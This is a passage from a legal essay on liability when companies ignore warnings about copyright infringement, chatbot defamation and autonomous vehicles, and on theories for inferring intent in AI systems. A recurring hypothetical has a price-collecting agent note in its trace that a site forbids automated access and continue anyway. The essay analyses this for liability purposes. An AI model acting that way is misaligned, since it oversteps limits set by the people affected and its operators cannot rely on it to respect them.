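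The outcome may therefore depend on the technical setup. A developer that releases a model for others to run on their own machines is much like the maker of a video recorder. In the Sony Betamax case of 1984, the Supreme Court held that selling recorders was not contributory infringement, because people could use them lawfully. A developer whose agent saves photographs on the developer's own servers is in a weaker position. Ochoa notes that under the Ninth Circuit's "server" test, companies that host material can be direct infringers. If a court applied that test to the developer, the developer could be liable without having received a letter, but ignoring one could raise the maximum statutory damages to $150,000 a work.

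In Mukherjee and Chang's hypothetical, the intermediate case, a system copies protected works for a market report. After *Cox*, even a detailed letter to the developer is no longer enough for a contributory claim. If the court also treats the user as the one who made the copies, the copyright owner can recover from a person who never saw the letter and probably did not act willfully, while the developer that read it may owe nothing. This strange result gives judges a reason to look for a way around it similar to Frimpong's.

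### Lawsuits over ignored letters

*Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that plaintiffs filed eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month. Two earlier suits by film studios depend partly on letters that AI companies allegedly ignored. Both concern image and video generators rather than agents, but they raise the same question about what a company owes when its software keeps producing copies after a warning.

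In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, whose service generates images from written prompts. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes the infringement as "calculated and willful". The studios allege that they asked Midjourney to stop, or at least to adopt the protective measures that other AI services use, and that it ignored them and released new versions. They argue that Midjourney, which already blocks some violent images and nudity, could also reject prompts for their characters or screen the images it generates. The studios seek up to $150,000 per work, according to Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*.

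Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that Midjourney answered that it can't actively police tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners. That answer is awkward because Midjourney is accused of ignoring the owners' letters. It would have to show that the letters were too general to act on, or that it did act on them.

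The studios mainly claim that Midjourney itself makes the infringing images. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that they added secondary liability in case Midjourney argues that its subscribers make them. In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge to reject the contributory claim because of *Cox*, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). The studios replied that the motion did not address vicarious liability and that their complaints were full of evidence of intent, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026).

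No ruling on the motion appears to have been published, and the case is still in the evidence-gathering stage. On September 29 a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the images and videos it used to train versions 4 through 8 of its models, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Even if Midjourney wins on *Cox*, the direct claim will remain, along with the argument that ignoring the letters made the infringement willful.

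The other suit is against MiniMax, the company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. say MiniMax kept infringing after they sent it a letter documenting extensive infringement. In May 2026, two months after *Cox*, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case. He found that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026).

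The contributory claim survived because of MiniMax's advertising. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the company promoted Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used the studios' characters in its advertisements, which the judge treated as steps to induce infringement. A company that received the same letter but showed only landscapes in its advertisements would have had a good chance of defeating that claim. It would still have faced the claim that it made the copies itself, and the letter could have multiplied the maximum award on that claim by five.

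## Recklessness: false statements and physical danger

Few companies that ignore a warning want the harm it describes. More often, somebody reads the warning, thinks it is exaggerated and leaves the software running. If the risk was serious enough, this is recklessness, which many rules punish as heavily as acting knowingly. Some rules require the defendant to have noticed the risk, while others require only that it was obvious.

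### Noticed risks and obvious risks

In *Safeco v. Burr*, the credit-report case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated an obvious risk as enough for recklessness, regardless of what anyone at Safeco thought about it. Under the test that the Federal Bar Association (2007) quotes, a company that misreads a statute is reckless only if its reading ran a much greater risk of breaking the law than a merely careless reading would have. The Court also noted that no appeals court or regulator had published guidance that should have warned Safeco against its reading. An angry letter from a customer would probably not have substituted for such guidance, because it would not have made the statute clearer.

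In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that whether a defendant "knowingly" submitted a false claim depends on what it actually believed. The False Claims Act punishes anyone who does so "knowingly," which it defines to include recklessness. SuperValu and Safeway, supermarket chains with pharmacies, had to report their "usual and customary" prices when they billed government health programs. Whistleblowers alleged that they reported higher prices than many customers paid. The lower court had ruled for the companies because "usual and customary" was ambiguous and their reading was objectively reasonable, whether or not they had believed it at the time. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. As the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) explains, a plaintiff can win by proving that the defendant knew or suspected that the claim was false.

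The Court illustrated the point with a road sign that tells people to drive only at reasonable speeds. A driver who sees it may not know what speed that means. But suppose a police officer told the driver earlier that day that anything over 50 miles an hour was unreasonable, and the other cars are all doing 48. The sign is still vague, but the driver now knows that 60 is risky.

| What happened at the company | If the defendant must have noticed the risk | If an obvious risk is enough |
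|---|---|---|
| A manager read a specific warning, believed it and did nothing | Reckless | Reckless |
| Nobody opened the warning | Usually not reckless, unless someone avoided it on purpose | Reckless if the danger was obvious anyway |
| An engineer tried a fix and sincerely thought it had worked | Usually not reckless | Depends on how obvious it was that the fix might fail |
| A lawyer doubted the company's reading of an unclear statute, but the reading was reasonable | Possibly reckless, as in *SuperValu* | Not reckless, as in *Safeco* |

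A warning often turns carelessness into recklessness because carelessness usually means failing to notice a danger. Once a responsible employee has read that an agent is doing a particular dangerous thing, the company can no longer say that the danger never occurred to anyone. It has to defend its decision to continue, and it may have a good defense. A company that receives thousands of complaints a week, most of them unfounded, does not consciously run a risk each time it disbelieves one. If it investigates and reasonably concludes that a complaint is wrong, it isn't reckless even if the complaint was right.

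### Actual malice

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), American public officials who sue for it have had to prove "actual malice", and the Supreme Court later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; it does not require ill will. The plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and recklessness requires that the defendant actually had serious doubts about the statement's truth. Private individuals can usually win by proving negligence.

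When a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, nobody at the company that built it has written the accusation or doubted it. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models* that the company may still have the state of mind required by the actual malice standard if it receives actual notice that its software is producing a particular falsehood and refuses to act.

In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh considers a man who tells an AI company that its program has attributed made-up quotations about him to real newspapers, and that no record exists of the prosecution they describe. An employee can check this with a search. The company could then add the false claim to a table and run a filter that compares the model's answers with the table before users see them. If the company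 doesn't do so fairly promptly, Volokh argues, it is letting its program repeat a claim that the company knows is false. He compares the company to a bookseller, who is not expected to read every book but can be liable for continuing to sell one after learning that it contains a specific libel.

Volokh would not make the company investigate every dispute. If a credible newspaper actually printed an accusation and the accused person denies it, he is inclined to let the AI company report what the newspaper printed. His proposal works best for fabrications, which a company can check without deciding whom to believe.

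### Lawsuits against OpenAI, Meta and Google

*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how weak a case can be without a warning. When a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist realized the error within 90 minutes. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have believed the answer, OpenAI was neither negligent nor reckless, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's explanation that a developer is not negligent merely because it knows its model can make mistakes. According to Loeb & Loeb (2025), Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a defamation plaintiff can recover punitive damages.

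Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained and sued Meta over its chatbot's claim that he had taken part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on what Meta knew.

Starbuck then sued Google for $15 million. He had complained publicly about its chatbot Bard in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee had corresponded with him. Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. His complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools made between August 14 and October 17, 2025, including accusations of rape and a claim that he was convicted of shooting a man. Google told the court that he had misused its tools to produce the statements and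 had not named anyone they misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). PPC Land reported that Google's spokesman had said the claims mostly concerned Bard errors that Google addressed in 2023. That explanation covers his early complaints but not the 22 statements, which all date from 2025.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. When the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff must eventually prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers and that the complaint did not describe their contents. Adams replied that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached employees who could have corrected them but did nothing. She was also not convinced that the legal department played no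 part in policing the AI's output.

Delaware requires only that a claim be possible at this stage, so the ruling falls far short of a finding that Google was reckless. Google had hardly enough time to build a filter before the first listed statement, which came two days after the second letter, but the last statement came 66 days after the letter.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have an easier case against Google. Its customers canceled contracts after Google searches returned the false claim that the state attorney general had sued it, PPC Land reported. The company is probably not a public figure, so it would need to prove only negligence, according to Futurism's *Pants on Fire*. In January 2026 a federal judge held that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

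### The Munich ruling

German courts can order a company to stop making a false statement without deciding whether it was at fault. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" alongside a Munich publisher's name. People who searched for the two together saw an AI Overview, an AI-generated summary above the search results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The summary had confused the publisher with unrelated companies.

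The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a cease-and-desist letter on February 2. Google replied by email that it couldn't process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. They said a search on February 10 still produced a very similar text. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was only a search engine, and that German law makes search engines responsible for other people's content only after they learn of an obvious violation. On May 28, the regional court LG München I (2026) held in case 26 O 869/26 that the summary was Google's own statement. Google's AI had organized the material and answered the question in its own words, and none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious companies. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers this theory of direct liability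 the unusual part of the decision.

The ruling therefore did not depend on the warning, but the judges considered it anyway. They reasoned that even if Google had to check a summary only after a complaint, the publisher had complained by email and through the form, and Google had not compared the summary with its sources. They banned most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW that the ruling is not final and that Google said it would appeal.

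American courts could reach a similar conclusion about authorship, but a public figure would still have to prove actual malice. Google's slow handling of the letter only undermined its fallback argument in Munich, but the same history could decide the case in Delaware.

### Can a developer block a falsehood?

Developers can reasonably reply to Volokh that an engineer can't just delete a false accusation from a language model. The model generates new text each time instead of retrieving stored answers, so the same accusation may return in different words. A filter strict enough to catch every version would also suppress true statements, while a narrower one would miss many false ones. Google argued in Delaware that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem.

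In Starbuck's own list, the claim about the Capitol riot appears on four different days, so a filter that Google added after the first could have stopped the other three. The claim about the shooting appears only once, on the last day, so a filter based on earlier falsehoods would have missed it. To prevent new fabrications, Google would have had to stop its tools from discussing any crime in connection with Starbuck, or make them check each accusation against a real source.

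A cruder method is to block a person's name entirely. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false bribery story. This protected Hood, but it also prevented ChatGPT from discussing anyone else with that name.

Some errors are too subtle for either method. Sergii Grybniak, who settled a securities case, sued Google and X in 2026 over AI answers stating that a federal court had found he committed fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) points out that the regulator had accused him of fraud, but the court had found only that he failed to register an offering. The answers allegedly continued after he told both companies about the error. A filter would have to keep the accusation and remove the false claim about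 the court's finding, perhaps from the same sentence.

Volokh accepts that any filter will be imperfect and asks only for reasonable steps. He thinks a company that says blocking is impossible should have to prove it. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida policy group, similarly proposes that a developer lose its legal protection only if it fails to act within a reasonable time, taking into account scale and technical feasibility. The Munich judges were stricter. Google told them that liability would make AI search impossible but offered no evidence, and the judges observed that people can search the web without AI summaries.

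The developers' reply is a persuasive argument against requiring perfection, but a much weaker one against requiring them to try. A developer that emphasizes how unpredictable its model is will also find it hard to show that a problem has gone away. By the time of the Munich ruling, Google's summary had changed and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious companies. The judges still issued the ban, partly because they couldn't rule out that the algorithm would produce the old text again.

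The operator of an agent often has a simpler remedy. If an agent emails customers and a competitor complains that some of the emails contain a false accusation, the operator can hold every message that mentions the competitor until an employee has read it.

### Tesla and the crash in Key Largo

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. While McGee was looking for his dropped phone, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

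The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla knew drivers trusted Autopilot too much and had encouraged them to. Their lead lawyer called the name itself evidence of Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. McGee testified that Autopilot had failed him, as Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025) reports. After an earlier fatal crash, Tesla had also received an official warning in 2017, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that Tesla and other carmakers confine systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention better.

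*Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that on August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% to blame for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard of or indifference to life or safety. *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* (Gadget Review) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

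Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, filed a brief on July 9, 2026, and lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. Three times Tesla's share of those damages would be about $128 million. If the court instead tripled the victims' full losses, roughly $129 million before the reduction for McGee's fault, the limit would be far above $200 million and the punitive award could stand.

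The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury mostly blamed the driver, McGee. His larger share of the blame does little to rebut the recklessness claim, because Tesla allegedly ignored the danger that drivers would behave as he did. Tesla's better argument is that the warnings it received were general. Engineers could honestly disagree about how to carry out a recommendation to improve driver monitoring, and drivers using Autopilot were told to pay attention.

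### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to share the blame. In the fall of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded the cars passing buses that had stopped with their lights flashing and stop arms extended. The law requires drivers to wait because children may be crossing.

On November 20 the Austin school district wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents since the school year began in August. At least five happened after Waymo told the district it had updated its software. In one, a student had just walked in front of the car and was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo continued to operate at those times.

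Federal regulators had opened an investigation in October, after a similar incident in Atlanta. In December Waymo issued a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles, which for robotaxis means a software update. The cars had been running the new software since mid-November, but the district kept reporting violations. By late January 2026 there were more than 20, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. It found that in one January incident the car had stopped and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active, and the worker had wrongly answered no.

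Nobody was hurt in the Austin incidents, and no court appears to have decided whether Waymo was reckless. A court would probably treat the first few incidents as evidence of negligence at most, since Waymo may not have known about the fault. Waymo responded after the district complained, and an honest attempt at a repair is some evidence against conscious disregard. But each later violation made it harder to believe that the repair had worked.

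The best evidence against Waymo is that the district had suggested a temporary measure under which the company would have lost a few hours of business a day in part of one city. Waymo points out that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That is a good reason to let them operate in general, but it does not justify running a known, avoidable risk near school buses.

### California's police notices

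Police normally warn a dangerous driver with a ticket, but a robotaxi has no driver to receive one. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and let it go because their citation forms had no option for a driverless car.

AB 1777, a California statute whose main provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the car's manufacturer. The notice identifies the vehicle, the alleged violation, and the time and place. The manufacturer must send it within 72 hours to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

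The notice carries no fine, but it could matter more than a ticket in a later lawsuit because it is an official, dated record that the company learned of a specific problem. Twenty notices about passing school buses would be good evidence that somebody responsible knew the cars kept doing it. A company could still argue that the officer was mistaken or that it had since fixed the fault. AB 1777 also lets emergency officials order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. A company that ignored such an order would have difficulty claiming that it needed more time to investigate.

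### Who could face a criminal charge

Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless only if they noticed the risk and ignoring it was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Recklessly causing a death can be manslaughter. Reckless endangerment requires only a risk of death or serious injury, so it can apply even when nobody is hurt.

Prosecutors would therefore need to find a person who understood the danger. An engineer who believed the new software worked is a poor candidate. So is the remote worker who misjudged the signals, because a mistake made in a few seconds is more likely to be careless than reckless. A more plausible defendant would be an executive who had read the complaints, knew the update had failed and kept the cars running during school hours to avoid losing revenue.

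The company could also be guilty. For crimes such as manslaughter, the Code generally requires that the board or a senior manager authorized or recklessly tolerated the conduct. Federal courts can convict a company for a more junior employee's crime if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and meant to benefit the company. Either way, at least one person must have had the guilty state of mind. In the Massachusetts nursing-home case, prosecutors could not establish it by combining the mental states of several employees.

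In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Five days earlier, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck program had warned executives by email that the company's test cars were having too many accidents and that safety drivers were poorly trained. Prosecutors nevertheless found no basis for charging Uber. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone and whose inattention they could connect most directly with Herzberg's death. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

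## Reading a state of mind from the system's own behavior

In the Uber case, prosecutors had a safety driver to charge, but an AI agent often has nobody in that position. Suppose the price-collecting agent reads the retailer's notice on day 1 and writes in its reasoning trace, "This site forbids automated access. I understand. The price list is incomplete, so I will continue." Nobody at the operator has opened the retailer's letter or the log, and the system prompt does not mention such notices.

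A person who wrote that would have acted knowingly. But no human knew about the notice, so a rule that requires knowledge seems to leave nobody to blame. Some scholars would stop asking about intent in such cases. Others would look for it in the company's systems or in the agent's behavior, and a few have considered punishing the software.

### When nobody can explain the software

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that the tests courts use for intent and causation fail when applied to modern AI. A neural network, the kind of program inside today's language models, spreads each decision over a vast number of artificial neurons. No single neuron holds a distinct part of the decision, so even the network's creators may be unable to explain what it did. Lawyers usually prove a person's intent with emails, memos and cross-examination.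 They can't cross-examine a network, and its decisions reveal little about the intent of creators who could not predict them.

Bathaee sorts intent tests into three groups. The first concerns whether the defendant meant to cause a forbidden effect, as in market manipulation. A fund that tells a trading program to make money may not know that the program will do so by manipulating prices. The second concerns the defendant's reasons, such as a monopolist's business justification for refusing to deal with a rival, and nobody can state the reasons of a program they can't interpret. The third requires proof of intent before a claim can go ahead, as when someone challenges a neutral-looking law as discriminatory. Causation is difficult too, because negligence law generally limits liability to harm the defendant could foresee.

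This argument is much weaker after a warning, which makes more of the same conduct foreseeable even to an operator that doesn't understand the model. Bathaee was also writing before agents produced long written records. The price-collecting agent wrote a sentence that would be damning in an employee's email, though whether such text reflects how the model reached its next step is a separate question. In a Columbia Law Review essay, Ashley Deeks argues that judges should respond to the black-box problem by demanding explanations for what algorithms do.

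Bathaee rejects strict liability because a company can't take precautions against effects it can't predict, and because only large companies could afford the risk. The first reason is not entirely convincing, because an operator that can't predict what its agent will do can still limit the websites it visits, buy insurance or decide not to run it.

Bathaee prefers a sliding scale based on the software's autonomy. If software only advises a person, courts should focus on what that person intended and could foresee. If it acts autonomously, plaintiffs should have a lighter burden of proof, and poor constraints or monitoring should count heavily against the people responsible. The operator of the price-collecting agent would be in a weak position under this approach, since its agent ran alone at night with no limits and nobody checked the log. But when a statute requires knowledge, lowering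 the burden would take a new statute or a very generous reading of the old one.

### Liability without intent

Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the concern that people could escape liability by using software that has no intentions. According to Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, Ayres and Balkin identify two strategies the law already uses for entities without a single human intention. It either ascribes an intention to the entity or holds actors to a standard of behavior, usually reasonableness. For AI, Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards to the people and companies behind the software.

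This approach spares a court from deciding what the agent "understood". The court can instead consider whether a reasonable operator would have sent an agent to thousands of websites with no means of noticing an objection. The sentence in the trace helps the retailer because it shows that the software could pick out the prohibition, so an alert would probably have cost little to add. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that liability should depend on whether each actor behaved responsibly given what it knew of the system's tendencies. An operator that had already seen its agent ignore notices would therefore have to do more than one that had just installed the agent.

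A finding of unreasonableness can't justify a criminal sentence or triple damages under a statute that reserves them for people who knew. One could accept this result on the ground that no one deserves the heavier punishment without knowledge. But a company could then treat ordinary damages as a business expense and deliberately avoid learning more.

### The company's systems as its mind

Under the theory of systems intentionality, proposed by the Australian law professor Elise Bant, a company shows its intentions through the systems, policies and practices it adopts and keeps. People set up a system to get something done, so a court can infer what the company meant to do from how the system works, without finding that intent in any employee. Suppose a bank's billing program charges customers who have died. The first charge may be a mistake. If the bank refunds the family but leaves the program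 unchanged, the charges have become part of how the bank does business, whatever any individual employee thinks of them.

Australian courts have been cautious about adding up employees' knowledge. In *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016), an appeals court refused to find a bank's conduct unconscionable by combining what two of its officers knew. The High Court of Australia's decision in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024) is closer to Bant's approach. Captain Cook College used recruiters to enroll students in online courses, which the students paid for with government loans. It had been phoning new students to check their enrollments and, before any debt was incurred, withdrawing those who had never started. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards, knowing the risk that recruiters would sign up unsuitable people. The High Court held that the college had acted unconscionably.

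The case supports judging a company by the system it chose to run, but it is weaker authority for AI agents than it first appears. The Australian consumer statute expressly covers a "system of conduct", and a senior manager knew enough about the risks to be personally liable. The judges did not have to decide what a company intends when no human knows what its system is doing. American law gives this approach less support, as the Massachusetts nursing-home decision shows.

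If the price-collecting agent had encountered 40 such notices and continued after each one, a court applying Bant's theory could say that the operator's method of collecting prices was to continue despite objections. However, a company that decided to ignore objections and a company that never thought about them may run identical systems, so calling both intentional would treat the second company's oversight as a plan. A court could tell them apart by examining what each company did after the first complaint, but only once someone at the company had read a complaint.

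### Design and logs as evidence of human fault

Mukherjee and Chang propose a method they call Operational Agency, which uses features of the software as evidence about the people who built and used it. It has three parts:

- The agent's goals are evidence of intent. A developer that rewards a system for getting around copyright protection probably intends infringement. A goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" is more likely to show recklessness or negligence.
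- The agent's predictions are evidence of foresight. If the software flagged a risk, a court should treat the developer as having known of it, even if nobody there read the flag.
- The agent's safeguards are evidence of care.

For safeguards, Mukherjee and Chang rely on a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. If an alert for legal notices would have cost $2,000, and ignoring a notice had a 10% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the expected loss was $10,000 and the operator should have paid for the alert.

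The results go into a graph in which points represent people, companies and AI systems, and arrows represent commands or design choices. Each arrow gets a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, for its legal significance. In one hypothetical, a system copies protected works for a market report, and its developer has put speed of data collection above legal compliance. The system's log records a "high probability of copyright infringement" and then that it is proceeding because of its objective. The developer's arrow is heavy. The arrow of a user who innocently asked for a report is light, but it would be heavy if the user had told the system to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

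The sentence in the price-collecting agent's trace closely resembles that log entry, so under the method it would count strongly against whoever gave the agent its goal and left out a safeguard. Mukherjee and Chang find no fault if neither a reasonable developer nor the software could have predicted the harm, so their method is not strict liability.

The weakness of this approach is that it treats a company as if it had read its log without proving that it did. That is acceptable for negligence, and perhaps for civil recklessness, but not for a rule that requires actual knowledge. Honest experts might also disagree about the weights, although the same is true of many legal balancing tests. Mukherjee and Chang's article, dated March 4, 2026, argued that a pattern of infringement could help prove the knowledge needed for contributory infringement. Three weeks later, the Supreme Court decided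 in *Cox v. Sony* that knowledge is not enough, so in a copyright case their evidence about goals now matters more than their evidence about foresight.

### Measuring purpose in an agent

Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the humans behind it. They argue that judges already infer intent from outward signs such as persistence, and they tested whether an AI agent shows the same signs. In 50 trials, they told an agent to build a small web service with a login, then sabotaged the work with missing software, denied file permissions, conflicting network ports and corrupted settings. The agent almost never just repeated a failed command. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. It succeeded more often when all four problems occurred together than when the problems were mild, apparently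 because it had to abandon its first plan entirely.

This is good evidence that the agent's behavior was directed at a goal. It is weaker evidence of defiance, because the obstacles were technical faults and nobody had told the agent to stop. The goal also came from the experimenters. Likewise, the price-collecting agent's persistence shows that it was pursuing the price list the operator had asked for, but not that the operator wanted it to override an objection.

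Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a numerical score. Evaluators rate a system from 0 to 4 on purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V, acting without being prompted), temporal commitment (T, sticking to a plan over time) and coherence (C). The score is the average:

FIT score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

A score below 1 puts the system at level 0, and a score of 3.6 or more puts it at level 4, the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that an assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score about 3.0, which is level 3. They would require a lawyer to approve important clauses. They describe the score as a way to decide how much oversight a system needs, but have not yet tested it on real systems.

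The score would be a poor substitute for mens rea. A system rated 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3, even though it anticipated none of the consequences of its actions. The score also describes a system in general, so the price-collecting agent would have the same score before and after it read the notice.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, offers a test for a particular event. It requires a mathematical model of the situation, called a Markov decision process, that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability of every result. For a given outcome, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, a computer calculates three probabilities. P_max is the chance of the outcome if the agent did everything it could to bring it about, P_min is the chance if it did everything it could to avoid it, and P_agent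 is the chance given how the agent actually makes decisions. Then:

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. The intention quotient is 1 if the agent behaves as if it were trying to cause the outcome and 0 if it behaves as if it were trying to prevent it. In the experiment, Cano Córdoba required average agency of at least 0.5 before drawing a conclusion. A quotient of 0.75 or more counted as evidence of intentional behavior, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. A court could set these thresholds higher for a criminal case than for a civil one.

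The experiment simulated a car hitting a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the view. The quotient for the crash itself was 0.73, but agency was only 0.18, because the car could do little to change the result. Cano Córdoba therefore added similar scenarios that varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was in the way. The table shows the results for three simulated drivers.

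| Simulated driver | Scenarios needed | Agency | Intention quotient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intent |
| Ignored the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.64 | 0.53 | No conclusion |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence against intent |

The test gave sensible answers, but Cano Córdoba had designed the drivers to behave in these ways and did not compare the results with human judgments. The model had about 120,000 states, far fewer than an agent can encounter on the web.

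For the price-collecting agent, the relevant outcome is continuing past a notice. The agent can always stop or continue, so P_max is 1, P_min is 0, and the quotient is the probability that it continues. If it continues every time, the quotient is 1, which suggests intent. But an agent that skipped every notice without processing the words would also score 1, and a case under a rule about acting after a warning often depends on whether the agent defied the warning or missed it. Cano Córdoba acknowledges this kind of problem with the example of a car that misreads a speed limit of 30 as 80. The test would show evidence of intentional speeding, even though the car was trying to obey the sign.

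### Punishing the AI itself

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider the most radical answer, which is to punish the AI itself. They are concerned with harm that would be a crime if a person caused it but cannot be traced to any guilty human. They argue that punishing the AI would not be incoherent, since the law already punishes corporations, which have no minds of their own. A conviction could express public condemnation, and losing a valuable system could deter its makers or owners. They nevertheless decide against punishing AI because of its drawbacks and the drastic legal changes it would require. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

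Most other writers reject the idea too, often because it would require treating AI as a legal person. Critics surveyed by Mukherjee and Chang warn that an AI "person" would absorb blame that belongs to its developers and users. It could not go to jail, and it might have no money to pay a victim. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", but EU advisory bodies opposed this, partly because it would encourage carelessness. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood.

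One proposal would meet some of these objections by treating an AI like a limited-liability company and requiring it to carry insurance. Victims would then be paid, but the insurance would not make anyone's conduct willful. If a court ordered the deletion of the price-collecting agent, the operator could start an identical copy within minutes, so the order would achieve little, like the Florida judge's fine of 50 megabytes.

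### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ most clearly when two operators' agents write the same sentence. The first operator gave its agent no rule about notices, and the agent continued past all 40 that it read. The second told its agent to pause at any notice and alert an employee, tested the instruction carefully, and saw it work. That agent then paused at 499 notices and continued past one. Nobody at either company knew about the notice in dispute.

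| Approach | No rule, 40 notices ignored out of 40 | Tested rule, 1 notice ignored out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule requiring a human's actual knowledge | Not willful | Not willful |
| Bathaee's sliding scale | Liability is easier to prove | Liability is harder to prove |
| Ayres and Balkin | Probably liable for carelessness | Probably not liable |
| Bant | Arguably intentional | A departure from the company's system |
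| Mukherjee and Chang | Evidence of negligence or recklessness | Evidence of reasonable care |
| Cano Córdoba's test | Quotient of 1, so evidence of intent | Quotient of 0.002, so evidence against intent |
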